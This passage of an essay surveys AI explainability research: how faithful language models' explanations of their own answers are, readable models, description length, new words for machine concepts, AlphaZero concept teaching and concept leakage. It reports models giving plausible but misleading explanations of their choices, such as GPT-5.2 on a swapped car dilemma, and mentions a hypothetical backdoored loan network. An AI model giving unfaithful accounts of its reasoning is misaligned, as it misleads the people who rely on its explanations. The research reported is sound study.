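If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% on a set of diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

For the placebo, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain in all five model families. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the original explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible account of how any capable model might reach that answer. The remaining tenth is evidence that models have information about their own reasoning that an outsider can't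 see, though it may partly come from notes they made while working out the answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Like GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca, the explanation was plausible but misled readers.

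In the income task, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, so the models did not seem to be hiding prejudice in general. Some errors were also unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently at different times can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the most likely answer would have had a gain of only 78%, and the model's own explanations achieved 36%.

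It is unclear how far these results apply to people, since the predictors were all language models. Hong and Roth also tested language models as readers, and explanations improved the models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points on average, compared with 2 points for the human volunteers. On the questions that both answered, the language model agreed with the people only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A language model may be able to use information that a person overlooks, so it is a poor substitute for a human reader in such tests.

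### Whether faithfulness costs comprehensibility

Making an explanation easier to understand can require making it less faithful, depending on what is wrong with it.

Sometimes a faithful explanation is too long for people to take in. The printout of the loan network's 5,000 parameters is an extreme example, and the eight-feature formula is a mild one. If the model has no short description, as with the function whose answers came from coin tosses, no rewording can make the explanation both short and faithful. But the loan network also had a one-line description that nobody had found. In other cases the reader may need only a better order, such as a summary first and further detail on request.

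A short explanation can also be false in places. "The network rejects people who earn less than $30,000" is easy to understand but wrong for a tenth of applicants. The 40% rule is exact, and stating it takes a sentence of about the same length. GPT-5.2 could have written, "When the numbers are equal, I save the women," which is shorter than the explanation it gave and fits both of its answers. Readers may therefore accept a false explanation for its simplicity when a true one would be just as simple.

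Finally, a short explanation can be faithful about what matters to its reader and leave out the rest. The dishonest programmer's network approves everyone whose debts are at most 40% of income. A rejected applicant who learns this knows a reliable way to get a loan. This explanation omits what happens to people with heavier debts, including the 4417 trick, but it makes no false claim about them. An auditor looking for fraud would need a different explanation, and might not know which one to ask for.

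In a qualitative study of a recommendation system, *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied how truthful the explanations were and how much of the system they covered. Coverage affected people's understanding of the system more than truthfulness did. More complete explanations of certain kinds also made people more inclined to think that reading them was worth the effort. These results are evidence against making every explanation as short as possible, although they come from people taking part in a study of explanations. Sarkar notes that everyday users of such systems rarely want explanations, and that reading one is sometimes not worth the effort.

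The eight-feature formula was also complete, but people did badly with it, so completeness helps only up to a point. That point depends on the reader's question. A trade-off is unavoidable when someone needs to predict everything a complicated model does, but an explanation can often be short, true and sufficient for a narrower question, such as how to get a loan.

### Models that people can read

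Developers can also avoid the trade-off by using a model simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. The explanation can't be unfaithful, because it is the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Scallan for *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that, contrary to the usual objection, such models are no less accurate for many high-stakes problems, including loan decisions, predictions of criminal behaviour and many problems in healthcare.

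Rudin's argument starts from the fact that data about people are noisy. Two borrowers with identical applications may turn out differently because one loses a job. When outcomes depend partly on luck, many different models fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. A large set often includes simple models, and a developer can choose one of those. Rudin and colleagues have proved that, under very general conditions, noise makes simple models perform as well as complicated ones.

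Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past loans, and the simple one predicts 80% of the outcomes correctly while the complicated one predicts 81%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test is little reason to prefer the complicated model. But if the complicated model really is one point better, it will predict 10,000 more outcomes correctly over a million loans. A lender with that many loans would have enough data to find out, and could then decide whether the extra accuracy was worth using a model that nobody could read.

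Readable models can be more accurate in practice because people can correct them. Rudin worked in New York on the first large-scale attempt to maintain a power grid with machine learning. The records were messy, and some dated to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data. The corrected models became more accurate than the black boxes.

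Rich Caruana and colleagues found a similar fault in a readable model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, probably because asthma patients with lung problems got prompt, intensive treatment, so fewer of them died. The model was accurate on past patients but could have been dangerous for an asthma patient who had not had that care. A doctor could see the mistake in the model and remove it by setting the effect of asthma to zero.

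This case for readable models is strong when there are a moderate number of meaningful inputs and a noisy outcome, as with loans. It is much weaker for text, images and sound, where a model may have to combine millions of inputs and known readable models perform far worse. A language model also has to store many facts, and noise doesn't justify leaving them out. Gao and colleagues tried to extend the approach to text with sparse language models, but these require a great deal of compute.

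Even for simple problems, a readable model doesn't guarantee that its users will notice errors. People who saw the readable apartment formulas were worse at spotting an inflated price. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the same formula to invent the apartment with three bathrooms. They could see that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they knew where it would fail. They had time to study the model, whereas their participants were trying to price one apartment after another. A bank with a readable model might therefore gain more by giving it to an auditor for a week than by showing it to a clerk next to every application.

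## How shared concepts shorten an explanation

An explanation only has to contain what its reader doesn't already know, so an auditor who has worked in lending for years needs a shorter one than a new clerk does. A bank can tell the auditor that its network "caps debt-to-income at 40%", but the clerk may first have to learn what debt-to-income means.

### What a name saves

Conditional description length measures how much shared concepts shorten an explanation. L(x | k) is the number of bits it takes to write x for a reader who already has the background knowledge k. A chess player can understand the 27-character sentence "Knight forks king and rook." Someone who knows how the pieces move but not what a fork is needs a longer explanation, such as this one of 104 characters: "The knight attacks the king and the rook at once. The king has to move, so the knight can take the rook."

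A concept's name is useful only after the reader has learned the concept. Suppose the concept takes 2,000 bits to teach and 300 bits to spell out each time. Teaching takes more bits because it has to prepare the reader for every case, while spelling it out covers only the case at hand. A name takes 12 bits, enough to pick one from a list of 4,096. Over n uses, teaching the concept and then naming it takes 2,000 + 12n bits, while spelling it out each time takes 300n bits.

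| Uses | Teach, then name (bits) | Spell out each time (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,012 | 300 |
| 6 | 2,072 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 2,084 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 30,000 |

At a reading speed of 20 bits per second, the lesson takes 100 seconds and each later use of the name saves about 14 seconds, so naming the concept saves time overall from the seventh use. Lage and colleagues' experiment used each name twice, which would be far too few times to make up for a lesson like this one. If the reader learned the concept at school, each use saves 288 bits, starting with the first.

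Background knowledge can shorten an explanation by at most its own length. The reader's knowledge k and a message that produces x from k together describe x, so, apart from a small correction,

K(x) ≤ K(k) + K(x | k),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. By the highest estimate of reading speed, a person takes in 1.6 gigabytes in a working life, and the human genome adds less than one. Suppose the shortest exact explanation of a model is 250 gigabytes long. Someone who had spent a whole career learning exactly the right concepts would still need more than 247 gigabytes. Greenblatt's guess that human concepts could make a model manual a hundred times shorter can therefore be right only if most of the longer manual is repetitive. For a narrow question, though, the reader may already know nearly everything that the answer requires.

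### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, H and M. Using concepts in the overlap shortens an explanation because the reader already has them. Outside the overlap are human concepts that a machine lacks (H − M) and possibly machine concepts that no person has (M − H). A possible example of M − H is the pattern behind move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

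The overlap can be large even when a model is trained without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games. But the overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers might use concepts people don't have, or they might no longer use the human concepts and retain only the conclusions about which move to play.

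The two circles are a simplification, since a machine's concept can match a human one in most cases and differ in the rest. Kim and two colleagues expect most concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection.

### The argument for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words, or neologisms, to communicate with machines. Some of these words would teach human concepts to machines, and others would let people refer to machine concepts.

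A new word replaces a description that might otherwise take a paragraph or a whole book each time. It also combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Words in everyday use tend toward a practical level of detail. Hardly anyone would need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a listener learns very little from a word as general as "thing". On this view, an exact account of a network's mechanisms is too detailed in the same way, and a test of its outputs is too general.

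A new word can also guard against wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label the neuron's concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably isn't the same as human sentiment. This is sensible, but the new label shortens an explanation less than a familiar word would, because readers have to learn its meaning.

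Their proof of concept uses Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one token to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Every other parameter stayed fixed, so Gemma behaves exactly as before unless the prompt contains the new token.

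One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions with "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word. Another new word was used to request variety. When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it picks 5 and 7 far more often than the others, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

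The researchers used both of those words to teach a human concept to a machine. To try teaching a machine's concept to people, they had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word, good_M, on the best and worst of them. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good_M", Gemma gave an effusive one, and when they asked for one that was "extremely not good_M", it refused. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 for "extremely good_M" and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". People can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but they could learn the same thing from one English sentence. The paper reports no test of whether people could learn a machine's concept from its new word.

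### Whether existing words are enough

Some people expect models to converge on human concepts as they improve, which would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen as machines overtake them. This is plausible, though a machine can also beat people by calculating faster with familiar concepts. Lomasov and colleagues' chess figures don't settle the matter, because they compare layers of one model rather than weaker models with stronger ones.

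Another objection is that existing words are already sufficient. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description may be long and hard to combine with others. Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. If a concept comes up only three times, spelling it out each time may take less effort than learning a new word for it.

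Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well ordinary language can replace a learned word. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, refusals and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples each. Then they asked the model what each word meant. Sometimes they requested synonyms, and sometimes they asked twelve open questions and had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and calculated

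share of gap closed = (score with the description − default score) / (score of training examples − default score).

| What the prompt contained | Average share of gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| New word | 92% |
| Long description | 83% |
| Best synonym | 39% |
| First synonym | 25% |

So models can often describe a learned word well enough for the description to have most of the word's effect. One exception was a word that made the model say "like" more often. Its description closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself.

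Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain English instructions. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers aimed at young children, the instruction did better, with 85.7% compared to 69.2% for the new word. When asked to describe the new word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes invented other words, including "poornessily".

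These comparisons favour English because the researchers generated the training examples from English instructions, so each concept already had a short English description. Hewitt and colleagues also tried a concept that is harder to describe: answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than the usual ones. With their new word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. This is better evidence that new words help control a model, but a person who types the word still doesn't know what makes an answer probable.

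A word that a machine has learned is also in a form that doesn't suit people. Park and colleagues trained 4,096 numbers per word, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A person would need almost an hour to read them and would learn nothing. Machines sometimes need much less to learn a word. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) found that language models could define only 13% to 30% of Korean words from the last year of their training data, but could infer a word's meaning from a single use. Some learned words are useful because people can't use them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) attach a learned word to harmful behaviour during training, then remove the word before release so that users can't type it.

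### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The most direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, and taught them to grandmasters. The final version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

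AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. At each position it considers, a layer of its network produces a list of activations, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept by a list of weights, v. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and looked for the v with the smallest total size for which

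v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. (A working version also has to exclude v = 0, which always satisfies this condition.) The concept is then something that the preferred plan has more of throughout, such as active pieces. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. Minimising the size of v sets many weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

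To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, with Elo ratings 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the many resulting candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. For comparison, training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

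The second filter tested novelty. The researchers extracted patterns of activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and tried to rebuild each v from each set of patterns. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

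"Novel" here means poorly represented in human games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too hard to play under time pressure. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat an opponent who has limited time and energy, while AlphaZero's training rewards the best move.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all won world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. For each concept, they tried to solve about four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried about four new ones. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the two tests and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name for any concept.

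| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the fractions work out to 9.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king position, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards.

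Every player improved, but the sample is very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would include at least eight rises about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this is too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even at that minimum, the 95% range for the average gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

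The study also describes no control group of grandmasters. The players may have learned something general, such as that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, strange-looking moves, which would help with any of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they always look for unexpected ideas. In their tests with programs, a student program trained on one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which gives some reason for concern. A larger study could check for this effect by showing half the players solutions for unrelated concepts before giving everyone the same final test.

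### What the players could put into words

The players' comments suggest they understood at least some of the ideas. One explained that a queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance, which the player described as "not natural". Others called the ideas clever or said they were hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

These comments are about single positions, though, and none of those in the main paper states what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The researchers found this difficult too. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

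A player who learns a concept from puzzles can use it but can't pass it on in 12 bits. Anyone else who wants to learn it also has to work through puzzles.

The journalist Grace Huckins discusses this study in the book *The Prediction Revolution*, which *MIT Technology Review* excerpted in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Huckins writes in the excerpt that it is difficult to judge how complete the players' understanding was. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, but thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break these solutions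 into manageable pieces.

### When a concept takes too long to teach

Smaller pieces help only if the reader has time to learn all of them. In five minutes, the rejected applicant can learn two 2,000-bit concepts and read 2,000 bits of explanation that uses them. At the same rate, a reader would need about 700 hours to learn all 25,000 features of the GPT-2 autoencoder that Ayonrinde and colleagues examined, if each took 2,000 bits, and would still know nothing about any particular output.

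The length of a lesson also depends on what the learner already knows. Four solved puzzles may be enough for a world champion, but a beginner would have to learn chess first. Schut and colleagues chose champions for this reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when something is just beyond what they can do alone. Even the best-prepared person may need more than a lifetime of lessons to learn some machine concepts. People could use a name to refer to such a concept, but they wouldn't understand it.

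### When a familiar word misleads

Using an existing word saves having to teach a new one, but only if the word means the same to the model and the reader. Hewitt and colleagues found a mismatch when they trained a new word to make Gemma answer in one sentence and then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma to "give me a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't.

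A longer description can have the same problem. For the word that stood for wrong answers, the description closed 127% of the gap, so it worked even better than the word. The description was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or misspellings, without any mention that the answers should be false, so a person who read it would have a poor idea of what the word meant.

Ordinary explanations carry the same risk. Suppose the bank retrains its network to consider time in the current job, and the network counts anyone with less than two years in that job as unstable. The bank then tells an applicant who has just left a job of ten years for a better one that the reason for the rejection was "unstable employment". The applicant assumes that the bank has mixed up the files. By using a familiar phrase, the bank avoided having to explain the network's definition, but the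 phrase misled the applicant about the rule.

Adding "meaning under two years in the current job" would fix this and lengthen the explanation by about 40 bits. Other differences take more bits to explain. If the network's concept differed from the ordinary one without any pattern, the bank would have to find the exceptions by checking the network's use of the concept against what people mean by it, and then list them one by one.

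## Whether shared concepts can be a measurable constraint

The bank can test whether its network uses "unstable employment" the same way its applicants do. It first has to decide whose meaning counts, for example that of loan applicants in this town. It then needs a way to find out what they mean, such as asking 50 of them to sort 200 job histories into stable and unstable. It also needs a score, such as the share of histories that the network classifies differently from most of the applicants, and a threshold, such as 5%, above which it won't use the phrase.

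Suppose the network classifies 60 of the 200 histories as unstable, the applicants classify 40 as unstable, and 25 are in both groups. The two classifications differ on 35 + 15 = 50 histories, or 25%, so the phrase fails. The bank then adds "meaning under two years in the current job" and asks the applicants to sort the histories again. The classifications now differ on two histories, or 1%, so the longer phrase passes.

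With a score like this, choosing an explanation becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise error(e), subject to L(e | k) ≤ B and mismatch(c) ≤ τ for every concept c in e.

Here e is the explanation, k is what the reader already knows, B is a limit on length in bits, and τ is the threshold.

How the bank measures error determines whether it needs the cap on mismatch. If a computer applies the explanation using the network's meaning of each word, "heavy debts or unstable employment" has no error, but a reader who goes by the ordinary meaning would be wrong about a quarter of the applicants without heavy debts, if the 200 histories are typical. If the bank measures error from readers' predictions, that error already includes the effect of the mismatch, and a separate cap adds little. The cap's advantage is that the bank can check a concept once and then use it in thousands of explanations, whereas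 a test with readers covers only the explanation they saw.

### Transferring a name

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give a mathematical account of when a machine's concept should be given a human name. They insist that the account specify who the reader is, because a word like "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

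In the simplest version of their theory, the world has properties, such as the colour and shape of an object, that determine what a picture looks like. A machine turns the picture into a list of numbers, which are its concepts. The human concepts are some of the properties, and each can change without affecting the others. Imagine a person with one knob for each human concept, who watches the machine's numbers while turning the knobs. If the person can work out which number goes with which knob, the knob's name can be transferred to the number. This requires two conditions:

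- **D1:** Each machine concept responds to only one human concept. As long as that one stays fixed, turning the other knobs has no effect.
- **D2:** The response is monotonic. Apart from noise, turning the knob up always raises the number, or always lowers it.

Several machine concepts may share one human concept, as when a machine stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. D2 excludes numbers that depend on the right thing in a confusing way. Suppose a number in the bank's network rises until debts reach 40% of income and then falls. This number meets D1, but a reader who sees a value of 0.3 can't tell whether the debts are low or high.

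Alignment also makes names easier to transfer. For 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, about 20 turns of the knobs are enough if the machine's concepts are aligned. If they are scrambled, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching them could take up to 2^20 examples, or about a million.

### An intervention finds what a correlation misses

To measure violations of D1, Marconato and colleagues use a score called EMPIDA (expected maximal post-interventional disagreement), which they adapt from earlier work by Raphael Suter and colleagues. For a human concept G and a machine concept M, it works as follows:

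1. Set G to some value g, let everything else vary as usual, and record the distribution of M.
2. Keep G at g, set everything else to particular values r, and record the distribution of M again.
3. Measure the distance d between the two distributions, and find the r that makes it largest.
4. Average the result over the values of G.

In symbols,

EMPIDA(G, M) = E_g [ max_r d( p(M | do(G = g)), p(M | do(G = g, rest = r)) ) ],

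where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of just observing it. A machine concept meets D1 if its EMPIDA is zero for at least one human concept.

Suppose an object's colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square) are set by independent fair coin tosses, and a machine concept is their exclusive-or, which is 1 for red squares and blue circles and 0 for the rest. Half of the red objects have a 1 and half have a 0, and the same is true of the blue objects, so the mutual information between the machine concept and colour is zero. It is zero for shape for the same reason. A tester who looked for correlations with one human concept at a time would conclude that the machine concept was unrelated to both.

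If the shape is fixed as round and colour varies as usual, the machine concept is 1 in half of cases. If the tester also sets the colour to blue, the concept is always 1. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½ × (½ + ½) = ½. The result is the same for square objects and for the other colour, so EMPIDA(shape, M) is ½. EMPIDA(colour, M) is also ½, and the concept fails D1.

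A tester who looked at colour and shape together would also have noticed the pattern without intervening. Intervention is necessary when the properties always occur together in the data. If every red object in a collection is round and every blue one is square, observation cannot distinguish a detector of redness from a detector of roundness. A tester could distinguish them by painting a round object blue and checking whether the detector still responds.

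Because EMPIDA measures the worst case, it can also expose rare exceptions. Suppose the bank's network has a concept for short job tenure, but the dishonest programmer has made it read "long" for anyone whose income ends in 4417. If 30% of applicants have short tenure, the concept is wrong for about 3 in 100,000 applicants, yet its EMPIDA with tenure is about 0.30. But a tester who never tried an income ending in 4417 would get a score near zero.

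Interventions are easy on a loan application or a computer drawing, where someone can change one feature and leave the others alone. They are harder when concepts affect each other. For example, nobody can heat a piece of metal without also changing its colour. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition of alignment to such cases, but say no existing score suits these cases. They also leave open how to estimate alignment when people have labelled only some of the examples.

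### Measuring leakage in bits

Concept leakage is one consequence of misalignment. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns the shape and size of white figures centred on a black background. Testers then move the figures towards the top right or bottom left corner, and train a second model to predict the corner from the first model's shape and size concepts. If the second model does better than guessing, the concepts named shape and size also contain information about position.

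The leakage Λ is the improvement in the average log-probability of the right answer when the best possible predictor has access to the concepts. It has limits on both sides:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y),

where M stands for the machine concepts, Y for the answer and G′ for the properties that the concepts should not encode. If each corner is equally likely, the upper limit is 1 bit. If the concepts reveal the corner correctly nine times in ten, and nothing more about it, the leakage is 0.53 bits.

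Perfectly aligned concepts have no leakage. Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that zero leakage shows the concepts contain no information about G′, but their proof reverses an inequality. Suppose the size concept also encodes the figure's vertical position, and the task is to predict whether the figure is on the left or the right. If vertical position and side are independent, leakage is zero even though the concept contains information about position. A leakage score therefore applies only to the task the tester chose.

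### Concept-bottleneck models

Leakage matters most in concept-bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. One such model predicts up to 112 attributes of a bird in a photograph, such as the colour of its wings, and uses them to choose among 200 species. A person can read the attributes as an explanation, and can correct a wrong one to see how the predicted species changes.

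Suppose a model of this kind has a single concept, "fur", and has to tell cats from dogs. All the animals have fur, so the concept should be useless. But the model could output 0.91 for every cat and 0.93 for every dog. Rounded to the nearest whole number, these outputs would make the concept look 100% accurate, but the last part of the model could use the second decimal place to tell the species apart.

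Concept leakage can make a model's explanation false. The journal version of Marconato and colleagues' paper, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, gives the hypothetical example of a "red" concept that leaks and so responds to a few blue objects. The model's explanation for its decision about one of these blue objects would be that the object is red.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a score for this called concepts-task leakage, or CTL. For one concept it is

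CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the model's version of the concept, c is the true value and y is the answer. In the example, ĉ contains 1 bit about the species, c contains none and H(y) is 1 bit if cats and dogs are equally common, so the CTL is 1. A second score measures the extra information that two of the model's concepts contain about each other.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage almost completely. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both got over 99% of concepts and about 99% of answers right. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. The first model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, but the second did 30 percentage points worse, because it had relied on information that the true concepts lacked. Across eight tests, the correlation with the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49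 to 0.84 for CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score.

But a low CTL isn't enough to approve a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept-bottleneck model, 0.108 for the leakiest of the four designs it compared, and 0.002 for the ECBM design. ECBM's CTL is so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A regulator who set a threshold on CTL alone would pass a model whose concepts played no part in its decisions.

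Thresholds are also hard to transfer from one score to another. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another score based on mutual information and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well a simple classifier predicts the answer from the model's concepts and from the true ones, which doesn't require estimating bits.

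### The case for some leakage

Lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model whose concepts include stripes and fur but not scales will be bad at recognising reptiles unless it gets the information some other way. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that developers should allow "benign leakage". To be benign, the extra information has to make up for the missing concepts and be separate enough from the named ones that a person can correct a named concept without destroying the extra information.

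Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had to rely on those 22, while a second also had 500 unnamed numbers. Training penalised the second model for wrong answers when it received the true concepts.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species predicted correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (AUC, where 100% is perfect) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

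The leaky model also became more accurate when given true concepts, and with several of them it was more accurate than the stricter model with all 22. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's final step. The two models' lists shared 4.3 inputs on average, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the stricter model trained from different random starting points.

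This is good evidence that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model, but weaker evidence that they can understand the leaky model equally well. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones change the answer, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that this happens often. A reader who sees only the 22 concepts can't take the small weights into account. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the explanation is still partly right, and that the stricter model also explains the task only partially. The leaky model is clearly better for someone who needs a correct answer, but someone who needs to predict the model's mistakes might prefer the stricter one.

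### Natural latents

So far, testers have needed people's labels to find out what a human concept means. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a theory that identifies concepts two observers can translate even if neither knows how the other thinks.

The two observers, Alice and Bob, see two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden quantity of their own, called a latent. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

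- **Mediation:** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The error is the mutual information that remains between them, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The error is the remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), whichever is larger.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant samples of the gas have the same temperature, so either one is enough to measure it. Once the temperature is known, knowing the positions of the molecules in one sample doesn't help predict the positions of those in the other.

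If Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition, it determines Alice's natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice can calculate her latent Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, with the same result. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results must be independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Bob's latent fixes the value of Λ.

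Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice can be sure that Bob can recover her latent in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

When the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

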